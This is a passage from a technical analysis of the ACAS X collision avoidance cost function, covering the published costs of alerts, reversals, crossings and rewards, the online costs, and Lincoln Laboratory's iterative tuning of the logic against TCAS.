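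Compared with the optimised logic, TCAS avoided 25 more NMACs but issued alerts in 38,000 more encounters, or about 1,500 for each additional NMAC avoided. If only these two measures count, TCAS is better only if the alert cost is below about 0.00066. All the alert costs in the three reports' cost tables and tests are higher than this, except for the lowest points on the trade-off curves.

The 2010 logic had thus already beaten TCAS under its own cost function, but its developers still wanted fewer NMACs. It would also have failed the later requirement that ACAS X match TCAS on every measure. The alert cost is therefore better understood as a way to tune the logic than as a measure of how many alerts an NMAC is worth.

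The clearest published effect of changing only the alert cost comes from a variant that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos call robust. At each step of the calculation, this variant assumes the worst of three models, which differ in how sharply the aircraft accelerate. Per 10,000 encounters:

| Logic | Alert cost | NMACs | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | none | 113 | 9,290 |
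| Standard optimised logic | 0.01 | 9 | 9,320 |
| Robust variant | 0.01 | 3 | 9,630 |
| Robust variant | 0.1 | 29 | 8,310 |

Making alerts ten times as expensive removed 1,320 alerts and added 26 NMACs, which is about 0.02 NMACs for each alert saved. That lies between the two alert costs, 0.01 and 0.1, as the inequality predicts. The agreement was not guaranteed, because the simulated aircraft did not follow the models used for the optimisation and the function contained other costs. With the higher alert cost, the robust variant still had about a quarter of the NMACs of TCAS. (The 2011 text describes the improvement as an order of magnitude, but its own figures give a factor of four.)

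The alert rates here are much higher than in the 2010 test, so the two tables are not comparable. A later test in the 2011 report, with realistic sensor noise and an alert cost of 0.01, gave 7 NMACs and 20,100 alerts per 100,000 encounters, compared with 14 and 50,300 for TCAS. By then the logic could strengthen and reverse its advisories and took horizontal motion into account, so the lower alert cost cannot be the only reason for the improvement since 2010.

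The same alert cost can also produce very different alert rates. In one test, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos kept the costs fixed, with an alert at 0.001, and changed only how the aircraft estimated the time to a potential NMAC. Dividing the distance by the closing speed produced alerts in 94% of encounters and 1 NMAC per million encounters. A precomputed table of probabilities for that time reduced alerts to 54%, with 2 NMACs per million. Estimating the probabilities in flight from 100 sampled paths reduced alerts to 40%, with 11 NMACs per million. An engineer who changes the estimator therefore has to recheck the alert cost.

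### The published costs side by side

| Event | 2010 | 2011 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alert | 0.1 | 0.01 (0.001 in some tests) | 0.0025 |
| Reversal | – | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Strengthening | – | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Weakening | – | – | 0.001 |
| Switching advisories | – | – | 0.001 |
| Change in vertical rate | – | – | 0.00003 (no unit given) |
| Corrective advisory, more than 500 ft apart | – | – | 0.01 |
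| Corrective advisory, more than 1,000 ft apart | – | – | 0.03 |
| Crossing, more than 500 ft apart | – | – | 0.01 |
| Do not climb; do not descend | – | – | −0.0001 each |
| Maintain | – | – | −0.0004 |
| Clear of conflict | – | −0.0001 (−0.000001 in some tests) | −0.000000001 |
| Preventive advisory during a crossing | – | – | 1 |
| Maintain at less than 1,500 ft/min | – | – | 1 |
| Prohibited transition | – | – | 1 |

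Much of the growth came from the larger choice of advisories. The 2010 logic had only a climb and a descent, and it kept whichever it issued until the end of the encounter. The 2011 logic added stronger versions and reversals, but still no preventive advisories. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos mention a debate among TCAS developers about whether preventive advisories were useful. The function did not need costs for choosing between mild and demanding advisories until the logic included "do not climb", "do not descend" and maintain advisories.

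The cost of a first alert also fell relative to that of a later reversal, from equal in 2011 to less than a third in 2013. The 2013 value of 0.0025 is only the base cost. For a climb or descent alert, the cost function adds a penalty for the change in vertical rate and further penalties when the aircraft are far apart vertically.

Three of the new entries have a cost of 1, the same as an NMAC. Since no advisory can reduce the probability of an NMAC by more than 1, these costs in practice ban the advisories they apply to. One of them restricts "maintain" advisories to aircraft already climbing or descending at 1,500 ft/min or more.

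### The cost of changing vertical rate

The 2013 table lists a cost of 0.00003 for a "change in $\dot{h}$", where $\dot{h}$ is the vertical rate. This cost presumably applies to each unit of difference between the present rate and the advised one, because a flat cost that small would hardly affect any decision. Asmar and Kochenderfer do not give the unit, and the two likely units differ by a factor of 60.

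If the penalty for changing vertical rate is applied per ft/min, telling a level aircraft to climb at 1,500 ft/min adds a penalty of 0.045, which is 18 times the cost of the alert. To justify the alert, the climb would have to cut the probability of an NMAC by more than 1 in 21. If the penalty is applied per ft/s, the same change is 25 ft/s, so the penalty is 0.00075 and the required reduction is only about 1 in 308.

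The unit also affects how readily the logic starts with a mild advisory. Suppose a level aircraft is less than 500 ft below an intruder, and "do not climb" might be enough. If it is not, the logic will have to strengthen it to a descent, at a further cost of 0.009. Let $r$ be the charge for the change in rate and $q$ the probability that the logic will have to strengthen. Ignoring the small switching cost and any difference in NMAC risk, starting mildly is cheaper when

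$$0.0024 + q\,(0.009 + r) < 0.0025 + r$$

If the penalty is per ft/s, $q$ has to be below about 9%, so the logic would issue the mild advisory only when it was fairly sure to suffice. If the penalty is per ft/min, $q$ only has to be below about 84%, so the logic would nearly always try the mild advisory first.

The rate charge seems more likely to be per ft/s than per ft/min, judging by the sizes of the other costs, though this does not prove it and the report gives vertical rates in ft/min throughout. If it is per ft/s, the charge is of the same order as the alert cost and the rewards, so each could influence the choice. With ft/min, an ordinary climb would incur a charge of 0.045, making the 0.01 surcharge beyond 500 ft a minor addition and the 0.0001 reward for a mild advisory negligible.

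The table also does not show whether the charge applies once or every second until the aircraft reaches the advised rate. If it recurs, the rate charge for a first climb is at least five times as large as calculated here, because the modelled pilot does nothing for the first five seconds. If the charge is also per ft/s, the alert and rate charges would total at least 0.00625, about twice the 0.00325 for a one-time charge.

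### Surcharges at larger separations

Two of the 2013 costs correspond to the normal operations that caused most TCAS alerts. A corrective advisory costs an extra 0.01 when the aircraft are more than 500 ft apart vertically, and 0.03 when they are more than 1,000 ft apart. Including the 0.0025 for the alert but leaving out the rate charge, the advisory has to reduce the probability of an NMAC by more than 1 in 80 in the first case and 1 in 31 in the second. (If an aircraft beyond 1,000 ft pays both surcharges, the second figure becomes 1 in 24.)

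Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had suggested discouraging advisories between level aircraft more than 500 ft apart. The 2013 surcharge applies whether or not the aircraft are level, but it does not apply to preventive advisories. This fits the team's goal for visual separation, which was to give no alert or only a preventive one. Two aircraft exactly 500 ft apart are at the edge of the surcharge's range, so if they drift towards each other, the surcharge no longer discourages a corrective advisory as the danger grows.

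The 1,000 ft surcharge works mainly by delaying the alert. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 ft/min and is 1,300 ft below a level intruder. Any corrective advisory issued now incurs the 0.03 surcharge. In 12 seconds the aircraft will be 1,000 ft below, and the surcharge will drop to 0.01. The recursion includes this lower surcharge when it calculates the cost of waiting. If the crew intends to level off 1,000 ft below the intruder, they will have begun to do so within those 12 seconds, and the system may not have to alert.

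For a climbing aircraft, "do not climb" is corrective and incurs the same 0.03 cost as a descent, so the logic's preference for a level-off has to come from the cost on vertical rate change and the reward for "do not climb". Levelling off from a 1,500 ft/min climb changes the rate by 1,500 ft/min, while descending at 1,500 ft/min changes it by 3,000. If the rate cost applies per ft/s, the level-off's total cost is lower by 0.00085, and the logic would still choose a descent that reduced the NMAC probability by a further 1 in 1,000. If it applies per ft/min, the difference is 0.0451, and the descent would need a further reduction of about 1 in 22.

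### The cost of a crossing

The cost function adds 0.01 for a crossing when the aircraft are more than 500 ft apart vertically, and nothing when they are closer. At nearly equal altitudes, small movements determine which aircraft is higher, so a crossing involves little climbing or descending through the other aircraft's level.

According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, TCAS normally picks the sense that avoids a crossing if that sense should achieve the required separation, even when a crossing would provide more. A crossing penalty instead allows a crossing whenever it reduces the risk by enough. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos show why a crossing can be the right choice. In one of their plots, the ownship is climbing at 1,500 ft/min and the intruder is flying level above it. In some of these states, the logic issues an advisory to keep climbing because the ownship no longer has time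 to reverse its motion and pass below.

The optimised 2010 logic had no crossing cost. Kochenderfer and colleagues examined encounters in which only one of the two systems prevented an NMAC. The optimised logic alone prevented it in about 0.008% of encounters, and TCAS alone in about 0.011%. In some of the first group, TCAS issued an advisory that avoided a crossing but led to an NMAC. In one encounter from the second group, an intruder was climbing at 1,800 ft/min, and the optimised logic issued an advisory for the ownship to descend through the intruder's altitude. The intruder then levelled off, which resulted in an NMAC.

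That example is weak evidence against crossings. TCAS also began with a crossing descent in the same encounter. It succeeded because it could strengthen the descent when the intruder levelled off, which the 2010 logic could not do.

### What a first advisory costs in total

The table below adds up the 2013 costs of a first advisory for a level aircraft with an intruder above it. The totals rest on the assumptions that the rate charge is per ft/s, every charge and reward applies once, and the 0.03 replaces the 0.01 beyond 1,000 ft. The advisory has to reduce the NMAC probability by more than the figure in brackets.

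| Intruder above by | Do not climb | Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Climb at 1,500 ft/min (crossing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ft | 0.0024 (1 in 417) | 0.00325 (1 in 308) | 0.00325 (1 in 308) |
| 700 ft | 0.0024 (1 in 417) | 0.01325 (1 in 75) | 0.02325 (1 in 43) |
| 1,200 ft | 0.0024 (1 in 417) | 0.03325 (1 in 30) | 0.04325 (1 in 23) |

If the rate charge is per ft/min, every climb and descent in the table costs 0.04425 more. The cost of "Do not climb" stays the same, because a level aircraft can comply without changing its vertical rate.

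At 300 ft, the costs favour neither a climb nor a descent, so the logic chooses between them by their expected results. At 700 ft, a descent costs more than five times as much as "do not climb". This fits Holland and colleagues' finding that ACAS X tends to start with the mildest advisory that should be safe.

### Rewards for mild advisories

The negative costs for "do not climb", "do not descend" and maintain advisories are rewards, which, according to Asmar and Kochenderfer, encourage the logic to issue less aggressive advisories. A reward received only once does little more than break ties. A reward of 0.0001 offsets a 1 in 10,000 difference in NMAC probability, and the 0.0004 reward for a maintain advisory offsets a 1 in 2,500 difference.

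The effect is much larger if the logic receives the reward every second. The report states that the reward for clear of conflict is received every second, but doesn't state this for the other rewards. They may work the same way, since the table uses the same wording for all four entries ("Issue COC", "Issue DNC" and so on), and a cost that depends on the current action would naturally apply for as long as the action continues. But the state includes the advisory in force, so the designers could have restricted the reward to the first second.

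With payment every second, a preventive advisory would repay the alert cost after

$$\frac{0.0025}{0.0001} = 25 \text{ seconds}$$

and a maintain advisory after 0.0025 / 0.0004 = 6.25 seconds. The table covers the last 40 seconds before a potential NMAC. A "do not climb" held for all 40 would earn 0.004, leaving a profit of 0.0015 after the cost of the alert. A maintain advisory held that long would leave a profit of 0.0135. The reward for silence is far too small to compete. The logic would therefore gain by issuing such advisories early to aircraft in no danger.

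The published behaviour gives some evidence against this. Asmar and Kochenderfer plotted the advisories for head-on encounters with a level intruder, once with the ownship level and once with it climbing at 500 ft/min. In both, ACAS X alerted in a much smaller region than TCAS, and in the level case it alerted about 5 seconds later. If needless preventive advisories earned the logic a net reward, it should have alerted in a larger region. The plots are not conclusive, because random changes in the aircraft's vertical rate could turn a preventive advisory into a corrective one, and the resulting penalties could cancel the reward. The plots also don't cover an aircraft climbing or descending fast enough to receive a maintain advisory, for which the possible net reward is largest.

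### Costs added in flight

Part of the cost of a first alert depends on information outside the table. During the first three seconds after the system begins tracking an aircraft, an infinite online cost rules out every advisory, which gives the tracking software time to settle.

Height also limits which advisories can be issued. Asmar and Kochenderfer rule out all advisories below 900 ft for a descending aircraft and below 1,100 ft for a climbing one. The gap between the two limits prevents advisories from switching on and off when an aircraft flies near them. The limits are slightly higher for advisories to descend at 1,500 ft/min (1,000 and 1,200 ft) and higher still for advisories to descend at 2,500 ft/min (1,450 and 1,650 ft).

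"Do not climb" has a finite cost instead. Below 1,050 ft on the way down, or 1,150 ft on the way up, it costs an extra 0.005. That triples the base cost of the alert, so the advisory has to reduce the probability of an NMAC by about 1 in 135 instead of 1 in 417. The extra cost matters only in a narrow altitude band, because the general ban applies slightly lower.

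## Pricing changes to an advisory and its end

Once an advisory is in force, the system decides every second whether to keep, change or end it. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's 2013 table, a reversal costs 0.008, a strengthening 0.009, and a weakening or a switch between advisories 0.001 each. Each second without an advisory earns a reward of one billionth. These offline costs are small compared with the online costs that the system adds in flight, which reach 0.05 for some changes in the first ten seconds of an advisory.

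### Which changes are possible

The table lists the changes the model allows after each down-sense advisory, and the up-sense options mirror them. Clear of conflict can follow any advisory.

| Advisory in force | Can weaken to | Can strengthen to | Can reverse to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | – | Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Climb at 1,500 ft/min; maintain climb |
| Maintain descent | Do not climb | Descend at 2,500 ft/min | Climb at 1,500 ft/min |
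| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Do not climb | Descend at 2,500 ft/min | Climb at 1,500 ft/min; maintain climb |
| Descend at 2,500 ft/min | Do not climb | – | Climb at 1,500 ft/min; maintain climb |

A reversal from the down sense therefore always leads to a climb advisory, not "do not descend". Weakening a down-sense advisory always leads to "do not climb", which lets the pilot level off. The 2011 version described by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos could also reduce a 2,500 ft/min descent to 1,500 ft/min.

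Every prohibited transition costs 1, the same as an NMAC, which in practice bans it. The system can always end the advisory and stay silent instead, and the worst that can follow, an NMAC, costs no more. (The small rewards for mild advisories could tip the balance only if an NMAC were otherwise practically certain and the forbidden advisory practically sure to prevent it.)

A finite cost also works better in the table than an infinite one when a ban applies at only some vertical rates. The system averages the entries of neighbouring grid points, so one infinite entry would make the average infinite.

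### Reversing, strengthening and weakening

In 2011 Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos set the cost of a strengthening at 0.009, slightly below the 0.01 for a reversal, because a strengthening requires a less severe manoeuvre. In the 2013 table, a strengthening costs more than a reversal, at 0.009 and 0.008 respectively, but the cost of changing vertical rate can cancel the difference. For a pilot already climbing at 1,500 ft/min, strengthening to a 2,500 ft/min climb changes the rate by 1,000 ft/min, while reversing to a 1,500 ft/min descent changes it by 3,000 ft/min. If the rate-change cost applies per ft/s, it adds 0.0005 to the strengthening and 0.0015 to the reversal, bringing both to 0.0095.

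Asmar's MIT master's thesis from the same year, *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (2013), uses different costs but keeps the 2011 order. It lists 0.65 for an NMAC, 0.008 for a reversal, 0.005 for a strengthening and 0.001 for a weakening, with no separate switching cost. Dividing by 0.65, so that an NMAC again costs 1, gives 0.0123 for a reversal, 0.0077 for a strengthening and 0.0015 for a weakening. A reversal has to bring 60% more benefit than a strengthening to justify its cost.

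Events with similar costs can occur at very different rates. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos ran their 2011 logic through a million head-on encounters, with costs of 0.01 for a reversal and 0.009 for a strengthening. It strengthened 92,946 times and reversed 9,569 times, while TCAS strengthened 40,470 times and reversed 197,315 times in the same encounters. The cost sets how much benefit a change must bring, but how often a change brings that much depends largely on the first advisory. A logic that waits until it is clear which aircraft will be higher seldom has to reverse. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that a higher strengthening cost would mean fewer strengthenings but more alerts, more reversals or less safety.

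Changing an advisory can also interrupt the pilot's response, an effect that appears in no list of costs. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared two models of this interruption. In both, a pilot who receives a changed advisory has a one in four chance of responding to it each second, which gives an average delay of three seconds. In the simpler model, the pilot drops the old advisory immediately and follows neither until responding to the new one. In the more detailed model, the pilot keeps following the old advisory until then.

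They plotted the best actions under both models, with the same costs, for a level aircraft whose pilot had begun to respond to a descend advisory. The plot for the more detailed model had a region where the logic strengthened the descent. The plot for the simpler model had no such region, because a call for a faster descent would most likely have interrupted the one the pilot was starting. Asmar's thesis uses a model of the simpler kind, with an average delay of three seconds after a strengthening and five after a reversal. Its optimisation therefore penalises a change by more than the listed cost.

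A weakening seldom makes the aircraft safer, so the 2013 costs give little reason to issue one. The weakening and switching costs total 0.002, while the reward for "do not climb" is 0.0001. Unless the logic receives that reward every second, keeping the stronger advisory until it can end usually has a lower total cost. Consistent with this, Holland and colleagues found that in more than 100,000 recorded encounters, ACAS X weakened a climb or descent to a level-off only 14 times, compared with more than 9,200 times for TCAS. They attribute the difference to the milder first advisories of ACAS X, which leave less to weaken, and this is compatible with the explanation based on costs.

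### Costs that depend on the past

None of the offline costs depends on how long an advisory has been in force, so the logic can change an advisory within seconds of issuing it. In one of Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's sample encounters, it issued a descend advisory and strengthened it two seconds later. The simulated pilot responds to a first advisory after five seconds, so the stronger advisory came before the pilot had acted on the first.

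Penalizing quick changes more heavily requires the age of the advisory, which the 2011 state partly contained. The basic model assumed that every pilot responds to a first advisory after exactly five seconds, and the advisory variable counted those seconds down. A designer could have assigned a higher cost to changes during the countdown without enlarging the table. The probabilistic model replaced the countdown with two states, responding and not responding. This allows for variation among pilots but doesn't record the advisory's age, since a pilot who is not responding may have received it one second ago or eight.

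Adding a ten-second clock for advisory age to the state would make the table ten times larger, which online costs were meant to avoid. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had suggested adding height above the ground to the state so that the table could penalise descents near the surface. A height variable with ten values would make the table ten times larger again, bringing it to 1.5 billion states. By 2013, Asmar and Kochenderfer handled both height and advisory age online instead.

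If $b(s)$ is the weight that the tracking software gives to state $s$, $J(s,a)$ the stored cost of action $a$, and $m$ what the system remembers, the system chooses the action that minimises

$$\sum_s b(s)\,J(s,a) + \omega(a,m)$$

where $\omega$ is the total online cost. Asmar and Kochenderfer's main values are:

| Situation | Action | Online cost |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 seconds of an advisory | Reversal | 0.05 |
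| | Clear of conflict | 0.05 |
| | Any other change | 0.025 |
| First 10 seconds after an advisory ends | New advisory | 0.05 |
| First 3 seconds of tracking an intruder | Any advisory | Infinite |
| Near the ground | Most advisories, depending on height | Infinite |
| | Do not climb, in a narrow band | 0.005 |

Ten seconds is slightly longer than a pilot needs to carry out a first climb advisory. After a five-second delay, an aircraft accelerating at 0.25 g takes about three more seconds to go from level flight to 1,500 ft/min. The online cost therefore discourages further instructions until the aircraft has had time to reach the first advised rate.

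The paired height limits also require the system to remember whether the aircraft came from above or below, because that determines which limit applies. The pairing keeps advisories from repeatedly switching on and off. Between the general limits of 900 and 1,100 ft, the system may therefore alert an aircraft that has descended from above but not one in the same situation that has climbed from below. Asmar modelled these limits on those of TCAS.

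The restart cost also closes a loophole in the offline costs, where a reversal costs 0.009 with the switching cost but a new alert costs only 0.0025. Without an online cost, the logic could end a climb advisory and order a descent one second later for less than a direct reversal, and the pilot would hear three announcements instead of two. The loophole did not exist in 2011, when an alert and a reversal each cost 0.01. With the restart cost, the new descent costs 0.0525, so it has to reduce the probability of an NMAC by 1 in 19.

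The restart cost applies for ten seconds after an advisory ends, but Asmar and Kochenderfer count any new advisory within 20 seconds as a restart when they measure performance. A new advisory 15 seconds after the last one ended is therefore counted as a restart, even though the system adds no restart cost for it.

Other online costs coordinate the advisories of two equipped aircraft and handle several intruders at once. After finding an encounter with ten reversals, Holland and colleagues also put an infinite cost on every reversal after the first.

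### The same change at 6 and at 12 seconds

Suppose the system has told a pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min, and the intruder is now climbing too. The aircraft are less than 500 ft apart vertically, so no extra cost for a crossing or for large separation applies. The system can keep the climb, strengthen it to 2,500 ft/min or reverse it to a descent. The totals below assume that the switching cost applies to both strengthening and reversing, and they omit the cost for vertical rate.

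| Change | Offline cost | Online cost | Total | Required fall in NMAC probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal at 6 seconds | 0.008 + 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.059 | 1 in 17 |
| Strengthening at 6 seconds | 0.009 + 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 1 in 29 |
| Reversal at 12 seconds | 0.008 + 0.001 | 0 | 0.009 | 1 in 111 |
| Strengthening at 12 seconds | 0.009 + 0.001 | 0 | 0.010 | 1 in 100 |

Compared with keeping the climb for the rest of the encounter, a reversal at 6 seconds has to lower the probability of an NMAC by 5.9 percentage points, for instance from 8% to 2%. At 12 seconds, the required reduction is only 0.9 points.

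The online cost also determines whether a strengthening or a reversal costs less. At 6 seconds, a strengthening costs much less, which suits a pilot who has just begun to climb and would only have to climb faster. By 12 seconds, the two cost nearly the same, so the choice depends almost entirely on how each affects risk.

If the vertical-rate cost applies per ft/s, it adds 0.0005 to 0.0015 to each total, which changes little. Asmar's thesis uses the same online costs but a lower NMAC cost. With its costs, the required reductions are larger at 6 seconds, at 1 in 11 for the reversal and 1 in 22 for the strengthening. At 12 seconds they are 1 in 81 and 1 in 130.

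### When to end an advisory

Ending an advisory too early can put the aircraft back in danger. Suppose a pilot climbing at 1,500 ft/min receives clear of conflict and levels off, but the climb turns out to be still necessary. The system can then issue only a first advisory, for which the model assumes the slower pilot response. In the ten seconds after that advisory, the aircraft gains about 86 ft, compared with 250 ft if it had kept climbing. The difference of 164 ft is larger than the 100 ft vertical threshold for an NMAC.

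The optimisation model probably underestimates this danger. After an advisory ends, the modelled aircraft's random accelerations average zero, so on average it keeps its current vertical rate. In Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's sample encounters, the aircraft level off instead. A climbing aircraft stops gaining separation when it levels off, but the modelled one usually keeps gaining it.

Aircraft on nearly parallel paths pose another problem. The basic calculation stops at $\tau = 0$, when the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally, so an advisory at that point has no value. Aircraft meeting head-on stay that close for about a second, but two flying side by side can stay that close much longer, and either could still climb or descend into the other. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore repeated the step at $\tau = 0$ five times before working backwards, once for each second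 of the usual pilot delay. The resulting logic can issue or keep an advisory while the aircraft are already close horizontally.

An advisory that lasts too long keeps the aircraft away from its assigned altitude. Holland and colleagues show an encounter between two aircraft levelling off 500 ft apart. TCAS declared clear of conflict well after closest approach, while ACAS X ended its single level-off advisory shortly after the aircraft had passed each other.

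The reward for clear of conflict is meant to prevent such delays. Without it, keeping an unneeded advisory and ending it can have exactly the same expected cost. Let $\rho$ be the reward per second, $c$ the cost of an alert, $p$ the increase in NMAC probability from ending the advisory one second sooner, and $q$ the increase in the probability of having to alert again. Leaving other costs aside, ending it sooner is cheaper when

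$$\rho > p + c\,q$$

The FAA's 2014 illustration, from Castle's slides, uses $\rho = 0.0001$ and $c = 0.01$. If ending the advisory adds no NMAC risk, the logic ends it when $q$ falls below 1 in 100. With the 2013 values of 0.000000001 and 0.0025, the logic keeps the advisory until $q$ falls below 1 in 2.5 million. The 2013 reward is therefore small enough to act only as a tie-breaker, ending an advisory when it has practically no further use in the model.

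The larger reward also discourages alerting, because the system stops receiving it when it issues an advisory. Over the 40 seconds that the table covers, 0.0001 per second adds up to 0.004, so an alert that lasts the whole time costs 0.014 instead of 0.01. With the 2013 alert cost, the same reward would have raised the total from 0.0025 to 0.0065. The reward of one billionth per second adds up to only 0.00000004, equivalent to an NMAC probability of 1 in 25 million, so designers can ignore it when setting the alert cost.

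Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested the effect of the larger reward by computing the logic with a reward of 0.0001 and with no reward, keeping all other settings the same. They simulated 500,000 encounters between one equipped aircraft and two unequipped ones. The figures here are for TCAS-like sensors and for the variant of the logic that scores each action by its highest cost against any one intruder.

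| Per 100,000 encounters | Reward of 0.0001 | No reward | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs | 199 | 142 | 296 |
| Encounters with an alert | 71,200 | 72,800 | 76,400 |
| Encounters with a strengthening | 25,700 | 9,000 | 4,430 |
| Mean number of advisory changes | 1.90 | 0.91 | 1.30 |
| Mean time with an advisory in force | 11.8 s | 18.5 s | 19.5 s |

The reward shortened the advisories by more than a third and slightly reduced the number of alerts. It also increased NMACs by 40%, nearly tripled the number of encounters with a strengthened advisory and doubled the number of advisory changes. These increases probably occurred partly because the logic ended some advisories that it then had to issue again, and because it delayed some first advisories, which left less time to gain separation. Even without a reward, the logic's advisories were slightly shorter than those of TCAS.

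Encounters with two intruders are rare, and this early logic lacked the online cost on restarts that would have discouraged some of the repeated advisories. The results still support a very small reward, and the 2013 value is close to zero.

The 2013 report does not specify whether the 0.0001 reward for "do not climb" applies every second or only once. If it applied every second, continuing "do not climb" after the danger had passed would add 100,000 times as much reward per second as clear of conflict, so the rewards would not favor ending the advisory. The short level-off in Holland and colleagues' encounter suggests that the reward applied only once, if the version they tested used similar values.

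In the first ten seconds of an advisory, the online cost of 0.05 on clear of conflict usually outweighs all of this. If the intruder turns away two seconds after an alert, the system will normally keep the advisory until ten seconds after the alert. It ends the advisory earlier only if keeping it costs at least 0.05 more, for instance by raising the probability of an NMAC by 5 percentage points, or if the aircraft descends below the height where the system allows advisories. The designers accept that some advisories will last a few seconds longer than needed because this prevents them from repeatedly stopping and restarting.

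### What the stored values leave out

The table leaves out online costs, so the system compares its options unevenly. It adds the online cost of acting now, but the stored cost of waiting is calculated as if the same action would have no online cost one second later.

This can make the system put off a change that it should make immediately. Suppose again that it has issued a climb and now needs to reverse it. Let $r_t$ be the probability of an NMAC if it reverses $t$ seconds after the advisory. During the first ten seconds, reversing now costs $0.009 + 0.05 + r_t$. If the best plan in the table is to reverse one second later, the stored cost of keeping the climb is $0.009 + r_{t+1}$. The system therefore reverses now only if

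$$r_{t+1} - r_t > 0.05$$

In this example the probabilities are invented, and each second of delay adds 3 percentage points of risk.

| Seconds since the advisory | NMAC probability if it reverses now | Cost of reversing now | Stored cost of keeping the climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 0.069 | 0.049 |
| 7 | 4% | 0.099 | 0.079 |
| 8 | 7% | 0.129 | 0.109 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.159 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.139 | 0.169 |

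From 6 to 9 seconds, the system calculates a lower cost for keeping the climb than for reversing it, because the stored cost assumes that the system will reverse in the next second at a cost of 0.009. The system reverses at 10 seconds, when the online cost no longer applies. By then the expected cost is 0.139 and the probability of an NMAC is 13%, compared with 0.069 and 1% for a reversal at 6 seconds. A table that included the age of the advisory would have led to a reversal at 6 seconds.

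The delay is sometimes the right choice. If each second added only 1 point of risk, waiting until 10 seconds would cost 0.009 + 0.05 = 0.059, which is less than the 0.069 of reversing at 6 seconds. If the risk rises steadily, the system chooses wrongly when each second adds between 1.25 and 5 points. Below that range waiting has the lower cost, and above it the system reverses at once. Simulations of the complete system count any NMACs that such delays cause, but the total does not separate them from other NMACs.

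The mismatch also affects the first advisory. Suppose a mild advisory has a 20% chance of needing a strengthening within ten seconds. The table includes an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.010 = 0.002 for this, but with the online cost it is 0.2 × 0.035 = 0.007. The missing 0.005 is twice the cost of an alert. A calculation that included it would more often start with a stronger advisory, or wait longer before alerting.

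The restart cost has a similar gap. More than ten seconds into a climb, the system can end the advisory without an online cost, and the stored cost of ending it assumes that a new descent would cost 0.0025. Once the climb has ended, that descent costs 0.0525. The restart cost thus discourages issuing the descent, the second step of the detour around a reversal, but not ending the climb, the first step. The system may therefore end the climb based partly on the lower cost of a descent, then delay the descent because of the higher one.

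Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos point out that dynamic programming can normally choose an action with later restrictions in mind, such as an aircraft's limited rate of climb. The system loses this advantage with the height limits because it applies them online, so the stored costs don't account for them. Suppose an aircraft has come down to 1,500 ft and levelled off, and the system tells it to descend at 1,500 ft/min. The stored cost of that advisory includes the option of strengthening it to 2,500 ft/min. About nine seconds later, the aircraft passes 1,450 ft and the system can no longer strengthen the advisory. After another 18 seconds, the aircraft passes 1,000 ft, where the height limit rules out the descent itself.

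## Nine rounds of tuning in fifteen months

Lincoln Laboratory set its costs by repeatedly correcting them. In the fifteen months before a flight test planned for August 2013, its engineers produced nine versions of the logic, called runs, and compared each with TCAS. According to Holland and colleagues, the first run was already safer than TCAS and alerted less often, but it issued nearly five times as many reversals, 54% more crossings, and more climbs and descents for pilots to fly. By the ninth run, ACAS X did better than TCAS on all three.

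### One round

Each round began with a finished logic table. The team simulated ACAS X and TCAS in the same encounters, compared the results, and gave a ranked list of deficiencies to the engineers who tuned the logic. There were probably only a few of these engineers, since Holland and colleagues thank only four people for the tuning.

For each deficiency, the engineers identified the cost function terms that affected it. They changed those costs, recomputed the table and checked the result, repeating this until the behaviour improved. If no existing cost could produce the change they wanted, they added a new one. Kochenderfer and colleagues described the same process in 2012, adding that the full simulations began only once there was evidence that the changes had worked.

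Some requests to the engineers set target rates for particular measures, and others were general recommendations, such as to minimise reversals. The recommendation to minimise reversals did not specify how many extra alerts, or how much extra risk, was acceptable in exchange.

Nine runs in fifteen months is about one every seven weeks. Computing a table took about ten minutes, so nearly all of that time must have gone into simulation, inspection and deciding what to change. In 2025, Katz and colleagues described the expense of repeating the validation after every update as a drawback of this approach.

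Holland and colleagues take the improvement over fifteen months as evidence that the process is efficient. That period is not directly comparable with the nearly six years that TCAS Version 7.1 took, because those years included validating a system for service, whereas the tuning produced a prototype for a flight test. Formal work on standards for ACAS X was not due to start until October 2013.

### Logic plots and single encounters

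By counting reversals, the team could tell that a logic reversed too often, but not why, so they examined plots of the logic and individual encounters.

A logic plot shows which advisory the system would issue in a range of situations. The vertical axis is the ownship's altitude relative to the intruder, and the horizontal axis is the time until the aircraft pass. Everything else, such as the two vertical rates and the advisory in force, stays fixed. Holland and colleagues show plots for two level aircraft meeting head-on. About 26 seconds before they pass, TCAS issues a preventive advisory if they are 350 to 600 ft apart vertically, and a climb or descent if they are closer. The ACAS X plot shows no alert at 500 ft.

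An engineer can compare such plots before and after a cost change. For example, a higher alert cost should shrink the alerting region, and a cost on large rate changes should replace some climbs with milder advisories. Holland and colleagues report that the plots suggested improvements in some cases where ACAS X did worse than TCAS.

But each plot covers only a small part of the table. With 25 vertical rates for each aircraft and 19 advisory states, showing the whole table would take 25 × 25 × 19 = 11,875 plots. A plot also doesn't show how often aircraft get into the situations it covers, so a strange-looking region may hardly matter in practice.

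Replaying an encounter shows how the logic behaves over time, with sensor errors and a responding pilot. Experts used the statistical results to choose which encounters to examine and were particularly interested in reversals and crossings.

These inspections also helped the team judge the alerts that remained after tuning. ACAS X still issued some corrective advisories to aircraft that were supposed to pass 500 or 1,000 ft apart. The team suspected that these advisories were caused by imprecise altitude control, real failures to level off, or surveillance noise, and the individual encounters supported this. The designers want to keep alerts for crews that fail to level off, so the tuning should not have aimed to eliminate all of these advisories.

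### Ten reversals in 21 seconds

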